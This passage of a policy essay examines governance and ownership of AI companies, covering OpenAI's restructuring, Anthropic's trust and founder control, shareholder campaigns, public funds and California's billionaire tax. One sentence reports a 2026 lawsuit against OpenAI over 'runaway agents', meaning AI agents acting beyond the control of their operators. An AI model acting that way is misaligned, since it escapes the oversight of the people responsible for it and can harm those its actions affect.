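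The attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025, on conditions that went beyond those rules. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a review of more than a year, and the California Attorney General (2025) signed a separate agreement with the company. The charity appoints and removes the business's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The charity's safety committee can stop a product's release, and the charity had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors did not also sit on the business's board, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

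The caps on investors' profits disappeared, and the charity received a stake of about 26%. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told the newspaper that the charity's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Firing Altman was arguably an attempt to do that, but its failure supports his broader point. Most of the charity's directors also run the company they supervise, and two outsiders cannot outvote them.

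Still, the attorneys general preserved powers that OpenAI had planned to abolish, which no open letter could have done alone. They could do this because OpenAI was a charity and needed them not to object. Their leverage was strongest before the restructuring closed. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its runaway agents, it did not rely on the 2025 agreement.

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued to undo the restructuring and asked for $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal. The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* reports that in May 2026 a nine-person jury took less than two hours to decide he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and Musk said he would appeal. He also owned a competing AI company, so a victory would have weakened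 a rival as well as enforced a charity's promises. A public official is a better guardian for a charity than a competitor is, provided the official acts before the assets have moved.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic built a restraint into its share structure by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust a special class of stock that can elect a majority of the board. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company (Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*). The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves (NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*), but directors they choose could.

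The trust's weakness is that shareholders can change it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who worked on the arrangement, calls this power "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. Using it requires a large majority of shareholders, and the required share grows over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had not published the details, so outsiders could not tell how easily investors might override the trustees.

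Anthropic's stock-market filing in October 2026 shows that its seven founders control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four founders can therefore outvote all the public investors, although all seven own only about 9% of the company. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left.

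That is a weaker check than Anthropic's description of an independent trust suggests. The founders have little reason to use their power against trustees who agree with them, but a check matters most when founders and trustees disagree. Employees offer some protection, but only while the company needs most of its staff.

Founders at other companies hold more power than Anthropic's, with no trust alongside them. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes at Meta with roughly 13% of the shares, and Google's founders have a majority of the votes at its parent company. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also compares Anthropic with the New York Times, where a family trust elects most of the directors. Musk alone holds power at SpaceX, which now owns his AI company, whereas seven people share it at Anthropic (The Straits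 Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*).

Founder control can protect a safety promise from investors who want faster profits. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, Amodei said the company would take "as long as is necessary" to make its systems safe and would not bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Founder control would also protect the founders if they broke the promise. A company could reduce that risk by letting the trustees veto changes to their own powers and setting a date when the founders' extra votes expire.

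### What shareholders can change

Activist investors have occasionally won board fights at giant companies. In May 2021 Engine No. 1, a small investment fund with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, persuaded other shareholders to elect three of its candidates to the 12-member board. It argued that Exxon had no credible plan for a world that uses less oil, and it won because the large fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street supported some or all of its candidates.

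The new directors held three of the 12 board seats, which gave the activists a voice but not control, and they did not change Exxon's basic strategy. The company set a target for cutting emissions from its own operations, but in 2023 it agreed to buy the oil producer Pioneer for about $60 billion. The following year it sued two investor groups that had proposed a vote on faster emissions cuts.

Shareholder proposals on AI have asked for much less, usually a report on how a company uses AI or handles its risks, and have won substantial minorities of the vote.

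| Company and year | What shareholders proposed | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | A report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | 21% |
| Apple, 2024 | A report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | 37.5% |
| Netflix, 2024 | A similar report | 43% |

Even a majority vote would not usually bind the company, because most American shareholder proposals are advisory. The proposals at Apple and Netflix came from the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of trade unions, so they also gave organised workers a way to question companies where they had few members. Apple asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to let it leave the proposal off the ballot, and the SEC refused. In November 2025 the SEC said it would stop ruling on most such requests for the coming season of shareholder meetings, which left companies largely free to decide for themselves whether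 to exclude proposals.

Shareholder votes matter most where each share counts equally, as at Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. A campaign like Engine No. 1's could win board seats there, but it could not succeed against Zuckerberg or Anthropic's founders. Meta resisted its shareholders for years, but ignoring their concerns was still costly. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve claims over children's safety, an issue that shareholder activists had tried to raise at its annual meetings.

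Pension funds and other large investors could use their votes to ask for something more useful than a report, such as an independent director responsible for checking who can alter the company's models. But investors generally want a higher share price, and an AI system that concentrated power in their company might raise it.

### Would more competition make AI more dangerous?

Breaking up the leaders might also make AI less safe, since companies racing close rivals have a reason to skip tests, and each extra developer is another place a dangerous model could leak from. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a mathematical model of such a race, in which teams choose how much safety to sacrifice for speed, and the team with the best combination of skill and speed wins. In the model, adding teams can raise the chance of disaster, especially when taking risks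 matters more than skill. The danger also grows as teams learn how close their rivals are.

The model assumes that winning brings an enormous prize and that no regulator intervenes. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) adds real-market evidence from 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and garages that failed a car were more likely to lose the customer. Customers wanted a pass rather than clean air, and some buyers of AI may similarly prefer a powerful model to a careful one.

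Competition need not make an industry less safe if someone enforces safety separately. The United States deregulated airline fares and routes in 1978 but kept its safety rules. New airlines entered the market, and the rate of fatal accidents continued to fall. This suggests pairing competition policy with the audits and reporting duties that legislatures have begun to adopt for AI.

The tools a government could use also differ in their safety risks. Making Google or Amazon sell its stake in an AI developer, or making a cloud company treat all developers equally, would reduce the power of a few owners without adding another developer at the frontier. Forcing a developer to hand over the files that make up its best model would spread dangerous capabilities irreversibly. Letting rivals buy access to the model through a monitored service is safer, because the developer can still block requests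 to design weapons. Equal access to chips falls in between, because it could help both careful and reckless newcomers.

Merging the AI companies into one would end the domestic race but not the race with China, and it would create the concentration that competition law exists to prevent. Three or four companies can race as hard as ten, so today's concentrated market may carry the risks of both rivalry and concentrated power. An agreement to slow down would address the race more directly than a merger.

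Antitrust law could hinder such an agreement, because rivals who jointly delay their products may look like a cartel. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company still will not slow down alone. Congress could grant a narrow exemption for agreements on safety tests and release dates that a regulator has approved, while leaving prices, customers and hiring fully subject to competition law. There is a precedent from 2020, when the Justice Department allowed competing distributors of medical supplies to coordinate deliveries under the government's direction during the pandemic. An AI exemption should expire after a fixed period and require the companies to publish what they agreed. Otherwise, the leading companies could use it to keep newcomers out.

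## Would public ownership or wider sharing of the gains spread power?

Competition law leaves AI companies in private hands even when it works well. Some supporters of public ownership want to share the money that AI earns, and others want to share control over what AI systems do. The US government has recently acquired each without the other. In August 2025 it agreed to take a passive stake of nearly 10% in the chip maker Intel, with no board seats, according to Thubron (2026), *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*. It owns no equity in the steelmaker U.S. Steel but has a "golden share" that lets it veto plant closures and other major decisions, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*.

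### What a 10% stake would bring

If a public fund owned 10% of an AI company that made $50 billion a year in profit and paid it all to shareholders, the fund would receive $5 billion, or about $15 for each of some 340 million Americans. For the fund to pay everyone $1,000 a year, the company would have to make $3.4 trillion, close to what all American corporations together earn in a year.

Young companies usually pay no dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares instead. In November 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). A 10% stake would be worth $125 billion. Selling 4% of that stake each year would also raise about $15 per person, but each sale would reduce the fund's voting power.

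The same 10% of the shares could carry very different amounts of control.

| Arrangement | Yearly payment per resident | Control |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | $15 | 10% of the votes |
| Founders hold a share with 50.1% of the votes, as at Anthropic | $15 | About 5% of the votes, and the founders can outvote everyone else |
| A founder has 13% of the shares and 61% of the votes, as at Meta | $15 | About 4.5% of the votes |
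| The government agrees to vote with the board on most matters, as at Intel | $15 | Almost none |
| Golden share, as at U.S. Steel | Nothing | A veto over a list of decisions |

A fund that wanted influence could therefore accept less money in return for a specific right, such as a veto over who may alter the company's models. But somebody has to exercise that veto. U.S. Steel's charter gives a veto to Donald Trump himself, or someone he names, for as long as he is president, which moves power from the company's owners to one politician.

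### Publicly owned computers and models

A public body with its own computers and models does not need a stake in anyone's company. Several governments have started to build them.

| Project | Who is behind it | Money or scale | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalCompute | California, under SB 53 | The law provided no construction money | A consortium must propose a design by January 2027 |
| National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | US National Science Foundation | Planners asked for $2.6 billion over six years | A pilot has run since January 2024 |
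| Apertus | Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre | Trained on about 4,000 chips | Released in September 2025 |
| OpenEuroLLM | 20 European universities, companies and computing centres | €37.4 million | Building open models for Europe's languages |
| AI "gigafactories" | The EU, its member states and private investors | A planned €20 billion, for sites with about 100,000 chips each | Announced in February 2025 |

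These sums are far smaller than private spending. OpenAI raised $122 billion in one funding round in March 2026, 47 times what NAIRR's planners wanted for six years. The gigafactories come closest, but they depend partly on private investors. NAIRR's pilot also relies partly on the companies it might offer an alternative to. Nvidia pledged $30 million in technology and Microsoft pledged $20 million in computing credits.

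None of these projects can match the leading companies' models, but some useful work does not need the best model. The Swiss team published Apertus's training data and methods along with the model, so outsiders can look for hidden instructions in a way that no leading company allows. A court or city council could run such a model on its own computers, and no supplier could cut it off. University researchers with public computers could also test companies' models without asking a cloud provider that owns part of the developer.

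The gap in ability matters more for oversight. If ministries or companies used far stronger AI than the legislators and auditors checking them, a weak public model would not help much. Spending limited public money on testing and auditing would therefore do more for the balance of power than spending it on another general chatbot. Spreading control of the computers among universities, states and legislatures would also help, because a president can propose cutting a federal agency's budget. In 2025 the White House asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half, though it supported NAIRR.

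### Should a government own the leading developers?

Some proposals would go much further. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to beat China to artificial general intelligence, with large contracts for private companies. Gil Durán, who compares AI with nuclear weapons in Truthout, wants to take the technology out of private hands altogether.

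Supporters of national control have good arguments. Voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. Courts can make a public agency respect constitutional rights, such as free speech, that do not bind private companies. A single national developer would have no domestic rival to race against, and its profits could go to the public.

The United States tried public ownership with nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a civilian commission ownership of the country's nuclear materials and the factories that made them, and Congress set up a powerful joint committee to oversee it. Private companies could not own reactors until 1954. The law prevented private ownership of the bomb and kept the army from controlling its production, but it also made information about weapons design secret from the moment anyone produced it. Public ownership did not spread the power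 to use the bomb, because the president can still order a nuclear strike without anyone else's approval.

A government monopoly on advanced AI would be more dangerous than one on nuclear weapons, because AI could staff ministries and read a nation's e-mail. National control would also remove some checks on companies and officials. No supplier could refuse a contract, as Anthropic did in 2026, and researchers who objected to their work could not move to a competitor. Durán's own worry about a future far-right president applies to any leader who wants to stay in power, and it is hard to see what could reassure Durán once one administration controlled the only project.

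An international project would divide control among governments. Advocates often cite CERN, the European physics laboratory, where each member state has one vote on the governing council, so no single leader can redirect its work. But physicists at CERN publish their results, and its members do not expect to gain a military advantage over one another. The United States and China would find it much harder to share an AI laboratory on those terms. A joint project among smaller countries is therefore more plausible, but it is less likely to produce the most advanced AI.

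### Shares for the public

OpenAI has proposed sharing the gains from AI. In April 2026 it called for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every American citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund would probably need an act of Congress. According to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake, FT reports* (2026), the Financial Times reported in July that OpenAI had discussed giving the federal government 5% of the company and had suggested that other American AI firms do the same.

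A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth $62.5 billion at the company's November valuation. If five companies of that size each contributed 5% and the fund paid out 4% of its value each year, each American would get about $37 a year. The payment would grow if the companies did, but a stake this small would not replace a wage.

Critics quoted by Thubron warn that the government would be both shareholder and regulator. OpenAI had delayed the full launch of a model at the government's request the week before the Financial Times report. The administration was therefore discussing a gift of shares while influencing what the company could sell. A fine or a recall would lower the value of the public's shares. American states that borrowed against their tobacco settlement payments gained a similar financial interest in cigarette sales. An independent fund that held shares in thousands of companies would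 have less to lose from strict regulation of one of them.

On 21 May 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to explore policies including "universal basic capital concepts", according to Random Lengths News' *Gov. Newsom Signs Executive Order to Prepare Workers and Businesses* (2026). SFist's *Newsom Orders Safeguards For Workers From AI-Related Job Displacement* (2026) describes this as giving residents a stake in assets such as shares, bonds or public wealth funds. Unlike a basic income, which pays people cash, basic capital makes them owners who receive what their assets earn. Newsom also told officials to look at employee-owned companies and at severance pay in the form of shares, according to EIN Presswire's *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses*. The order did not change any taxes or create a fund.

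Giving each of California's 39 million residents a $10,000 account would cost about $390 billion, nearly four times supporters' highest estimate of what the billionaire tax would raise. At a 4% return, each account would earn $400 a year.

Smaller versions already exist. The US government deposits $1,000 for each American child born between 2025 and 2028, in accounts that invest in funds tracking American shares. Britain gave most children born from September 2002 a voucher of at least £250 to invest. A new government ended the scheme for children born after 2 January 2011, but those who already had accounts kept them. So individual ownership is harder to take away than a promised payment. But owning shares through an index fund usually gives people no control over the companies, because the fund's manager casts the shareholder votes.

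Many Americans already own part of the AI industry through their pensions. State and local pension funds held $578 billion to $707 billion in AI-related shares at the end of June 2026, 9% to 11% of their assets, according to an analysis reported in UA.News' *Пенсійні фонди мають до $706,6 млрд в акціях ШІ*. These shares carry votes. CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, held about 46 million Nvidia shares, roughly 0.2% of the company. Public employees and retirees elect six of CalPERS's 13 board members, so they can press the fund to vote for independent directors.

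Pension funds also show the risk of tying public money to AI. Nvidia's share price fell 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November 2026, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, suddenly resigned. The price recovered only part of the loss when he returned. A fund that holds mainly AI shares could lose half its value in weeks, and a state that relied on it would have to cut payments or raise taxes.

### What two oil funds have achieved

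OpenAI's proposal is modeled on Alaska's Permanent Fund. In 1976 Alaskans amended their constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into the fund, and since 1982 nearly every resident has received a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had followed similar trends. It found no effect on overall employment, but the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. People spend their dividends locally, which may create enough jobs to make up for some people choosing to work less. These results don't show what a payment large enough to live on would do.

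Alaska's dividend is popular but not secure. In 1999, 83% of voters opposed spending some of the fund's earnings on government services. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for that year's payment, and the state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the legislature could decide the amount each year. The constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. In 2025 each resident received $1,000, the same amount as in 1982, though inflation had cut its value by about two-thirds.

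Alaskans have had no more success against the oil industry than Californians had against their billionaires. In 2014 they voted to keep a tax cut for oil companies, and in 2020 they rejected a tax increase. In both campaigns the industry's side spent more than ten times as much as its opponents. In 2007 the head of VECO, an oil services company, admitted bribing state legislators during a debate about oil taxes. Cutting the dividend is politically risky, but residents still have little power over the companies that pay for it.

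Norway's oil fund was worth about $2 trillion at the end of 2025, more than $350,000 for each Norwegian. It pays nothing directly to individuals, but the government may spend roughly the fund's expected return, about 3% a year, through the ordinary budget. Parliament sets the rules, the finance ministry turns them into a mandate, and the central bank invests the money. This division of duties makes it difficult for any one politician to use the money for favours. The fund also publishes every holding and announces its votes five days before a company's annual meeting.

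The Norwegian fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares but may not hold more than 10% of the votes in any company. Even a fund this size often loses shareholder votes. In November 2025 it opposed a Tesla pay package for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion, which passed with more than 75% of the vote.

The Norwegian fund's reliance on American technology shares has also weakened its ethical rules. The same month, Norway's parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions while the government reviewed the rules. Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister, had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in the largest technology companies. A public fund that earns its returns from a few AI companies may become reluctant to act against them.

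### How much could a wealth tax raise?

A tax lets the public share the gains without owning companies. Economists published very different forecasts of how much California's rejected billionaire tax, Proposition 40, would raise. Its supporters expected $100 billion. Boll, Saez and Zucman (2026) defend that figure in *California Billionaires*, noting that the state's 250 billionaires had $2.3 trillion in July 2026 and pay about 0.2% of their wealth in state income tax each year. Saez also helped design the measure.

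Joshua Rauh and other economists at the Hoover Institution, a Stanford research centre that generally favours low taxes, reached a much lower figure. They explain how in libertylensecon's *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act*.

1. Supporters applied the 5% rate to $2.19 trillion, which gives $109.5 billion, and took off 10% for avoidance.
2. Removing homes, and people such as Larry Ellison who had left years earlier, reduces the $109.5 billion to $94.2 billion.
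3. Removing six billionaires who announced their departure before the residency date of 1 January 2026 leaves $67.5 billion.
4. European evidence suggests that the full response would be nearly twice as large, which leaves about $40 billion.

A revised paper in October 2026 by Benjamin Jaros and Rauh lowered the estimate to about $30 billion, partly to allow for the risk that courts would strike the tax down. It also estimated that the departures would cost the state $1 billion to $3.5 billion a year in income tax, according to *California's billionaire tax could leave the state $39 billion poorer* (Lin, 2026). If those losses were permanent, California would end up $38.9 billion worse off.

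Two assumptions produce most of the difference. One concerns whether people such as Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had stopped being residents. Supporters say the 77 days between the proposal and the residency date were too few to relocate fully to another state. Announcing a move does not settle the question, which the courts would have had to decide.

The other is how long the income-tax losses would last. Economists value a permanent loss by dividing the yearly amount by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. If the state lost $2 billion a year and the gap was 3 percentage points, the loss would be worth $67 billion today, far more than a one-off $30 billion. If the losses stopped after ten years, they would total at most $20 billion and the state would gain. Boll and colleagues argue that it is inconsistent to treat the tax as one-off but the migration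 it causes as permanent. The Hoover Institution's *CA Decides* replies that legislators could have changed the tax by a two-thirds vote, and that California has extended "temporary" taxes before.

The state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office, in *Proposition 40* (2026), expected the tax to raise tens of billions of dollars and reduce income tax revenue by less than $1 billion a year. By the same formula, that loss would be worth less than about $33 billion, so the state would probably have broken even or gained. The California Tax Foundation's *Wealth Tax Would Cost State More Than $3.5 Billion* (2026) put the yearly loss at $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion, but it included wider effects on business that are harder to measure. The $100 billion forecast looks too high because it allowed so little for avoidance and lawsuits. The forecast of a $39 billion loss looks too pessimistic because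 it assumes that departed billionaires never return and that nobody replaces them.

Studies of existing wealth taxes support parts of both cases. *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes* (Brülhart, Gruber and colleagues, 2022) found that cutting a Swiss canton's wealth tax by one percentage point raised reported wealth by at least 43% within six years. About a quarter of the increase came from people moving. Swiss tax offices rely on people to report their own financial assets, which makes hiding them easier. In Spain, Madrid chose not to charge a wealth tax that other regions collected. *Wealth Tax Mobility and Tax Coordination* (Agrawal, Foremny and Martínez-Toledano, 2025) found that the number of wealthy residents in Madrid rose by 10% relative to other regions within five years.

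*Taxing Top Wealth* (Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues, 2024) estimates that in Scandinavia, raising the top wealth tax rate by one percentage point reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by only about 2% in the long run, because moving away from the tax means emigrating. The Hoover Institution notes that nine of the 12 European countries with wealth taxes in 1990 had repealed them by 2025, partly because they were costly to run.

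Moving within a country is much easier than leaving it, so a national tax should raise more than a state one. The United States also taxes its citizens wherever they live, which makes a national tax even harder to avoid by moving. In The Nation's *AI for the People*, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, says his proposed federal taxes would raise $4.7 trillion from billionaires. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Constitution allows a federal wealth tax.

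### Would a wealth tax reduce anyone's control?

California's billionaires grew about 30% richer in each year from 2023 to 2025, according to Boll and colleagues. At that rate, a one-off 5% tax would take about two months of their gains and leave them with nearly as much to spend on politics as before, so it is mainly a way to pay for healthcare. An annual tax could slow the growth of large fortunes, but only if it continued for many years.

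Founders could also pay without losing control of their companies. If someone with Mark Zuckerberg's holdings sold 5% of his shares, he would still have close to 60% of the votes, down from about 61%. Meta nevertheless created a new class of shares so that Zuckerberg could raise the money without weakening his position, according to a Business Insider report relayed by the Egyptian news site El Balad. Khanna supported the California tax on condition that it exempt voting shares, an exemption that would have protected founders' control even more.

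Proposition 40, by contrast, may have let the state presume that a founder owned as large a share of a company as his share of the votes. The Tax Foundation, a research group critical of the measure, warned that this could push founders' real rate well above 5% (InvestmentNews' *California's billionaire tax would cost more than 5%, warns think tank* (2026)), though supporters disputed its reading of the text. A tax that deliberately charged extra for votes would give founders a reason to accept one vote per share. No country has tried this, and it might persuade founders to keep their companies private instead.

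Others want to tax AI directly, for instance by charging companies for each AI agent or each token, the small unit of text providers use to measure usage. A token tax is easy to calculate, but providers would probably pass it on to customers, and people running models on their own machines would escape it. Anthropic has said it is exploring a "digital dividend" for Americans, paid for by taxes on the AI sector. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) concludes that taxing automation makes sense while workers who cannot change occupation are still in the labour force, but not after they retire. It covers income and efficiency, but not the risk that a state dependent on AI taxes would protect the companies that pay them.

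### Have payments ever protected people's political influence?

The best evidence that sharing gains more widely can spread power comes from American pensions. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Campbell argues that Social Security gave older Americans the income, free time and motive to take part in politics, and that they wrote to Congress in large numbers when politicians threatened their benefits. *Human Capital and Voting Behavior across Generations* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2020) studied an Eastern Cherokee casino in North Carolina that shares its profits with members of the tribe. It found that the payments made children from poorer families more likely to vote as adults, but did not change their parents' turnout.

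In these cases people could already vote, and the money helped them do so more often. Payments can also buy support for whoever hands them out. *Government Transfers and Political Support* (Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito, 2011) compared households that received anti-poverty payments in Uruguay because they were just below an income cut-off with similar households just above it. Recipients were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to favour the current government over the previous one.

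Oil states can buy support on a larger scale, but scholars disagree about how much oil itself shapes their politics. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) found that countries dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed individual countries over many decades and found that growing reliance on oil did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil, and it still taxes its people heavily.

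Kuwait shows that a government can keep providing generous benefits after taking away political rights. The country has had a sovereign wealth fund since 1953. In 2011, as protests spread across the Arab world, the government gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, then about $3,500, and more than a year of free basic food. In May 2024 the emir dissolved the elected parliament, which could question how the country spent its oil money, and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Citizens kept their subsidies and government jobs.
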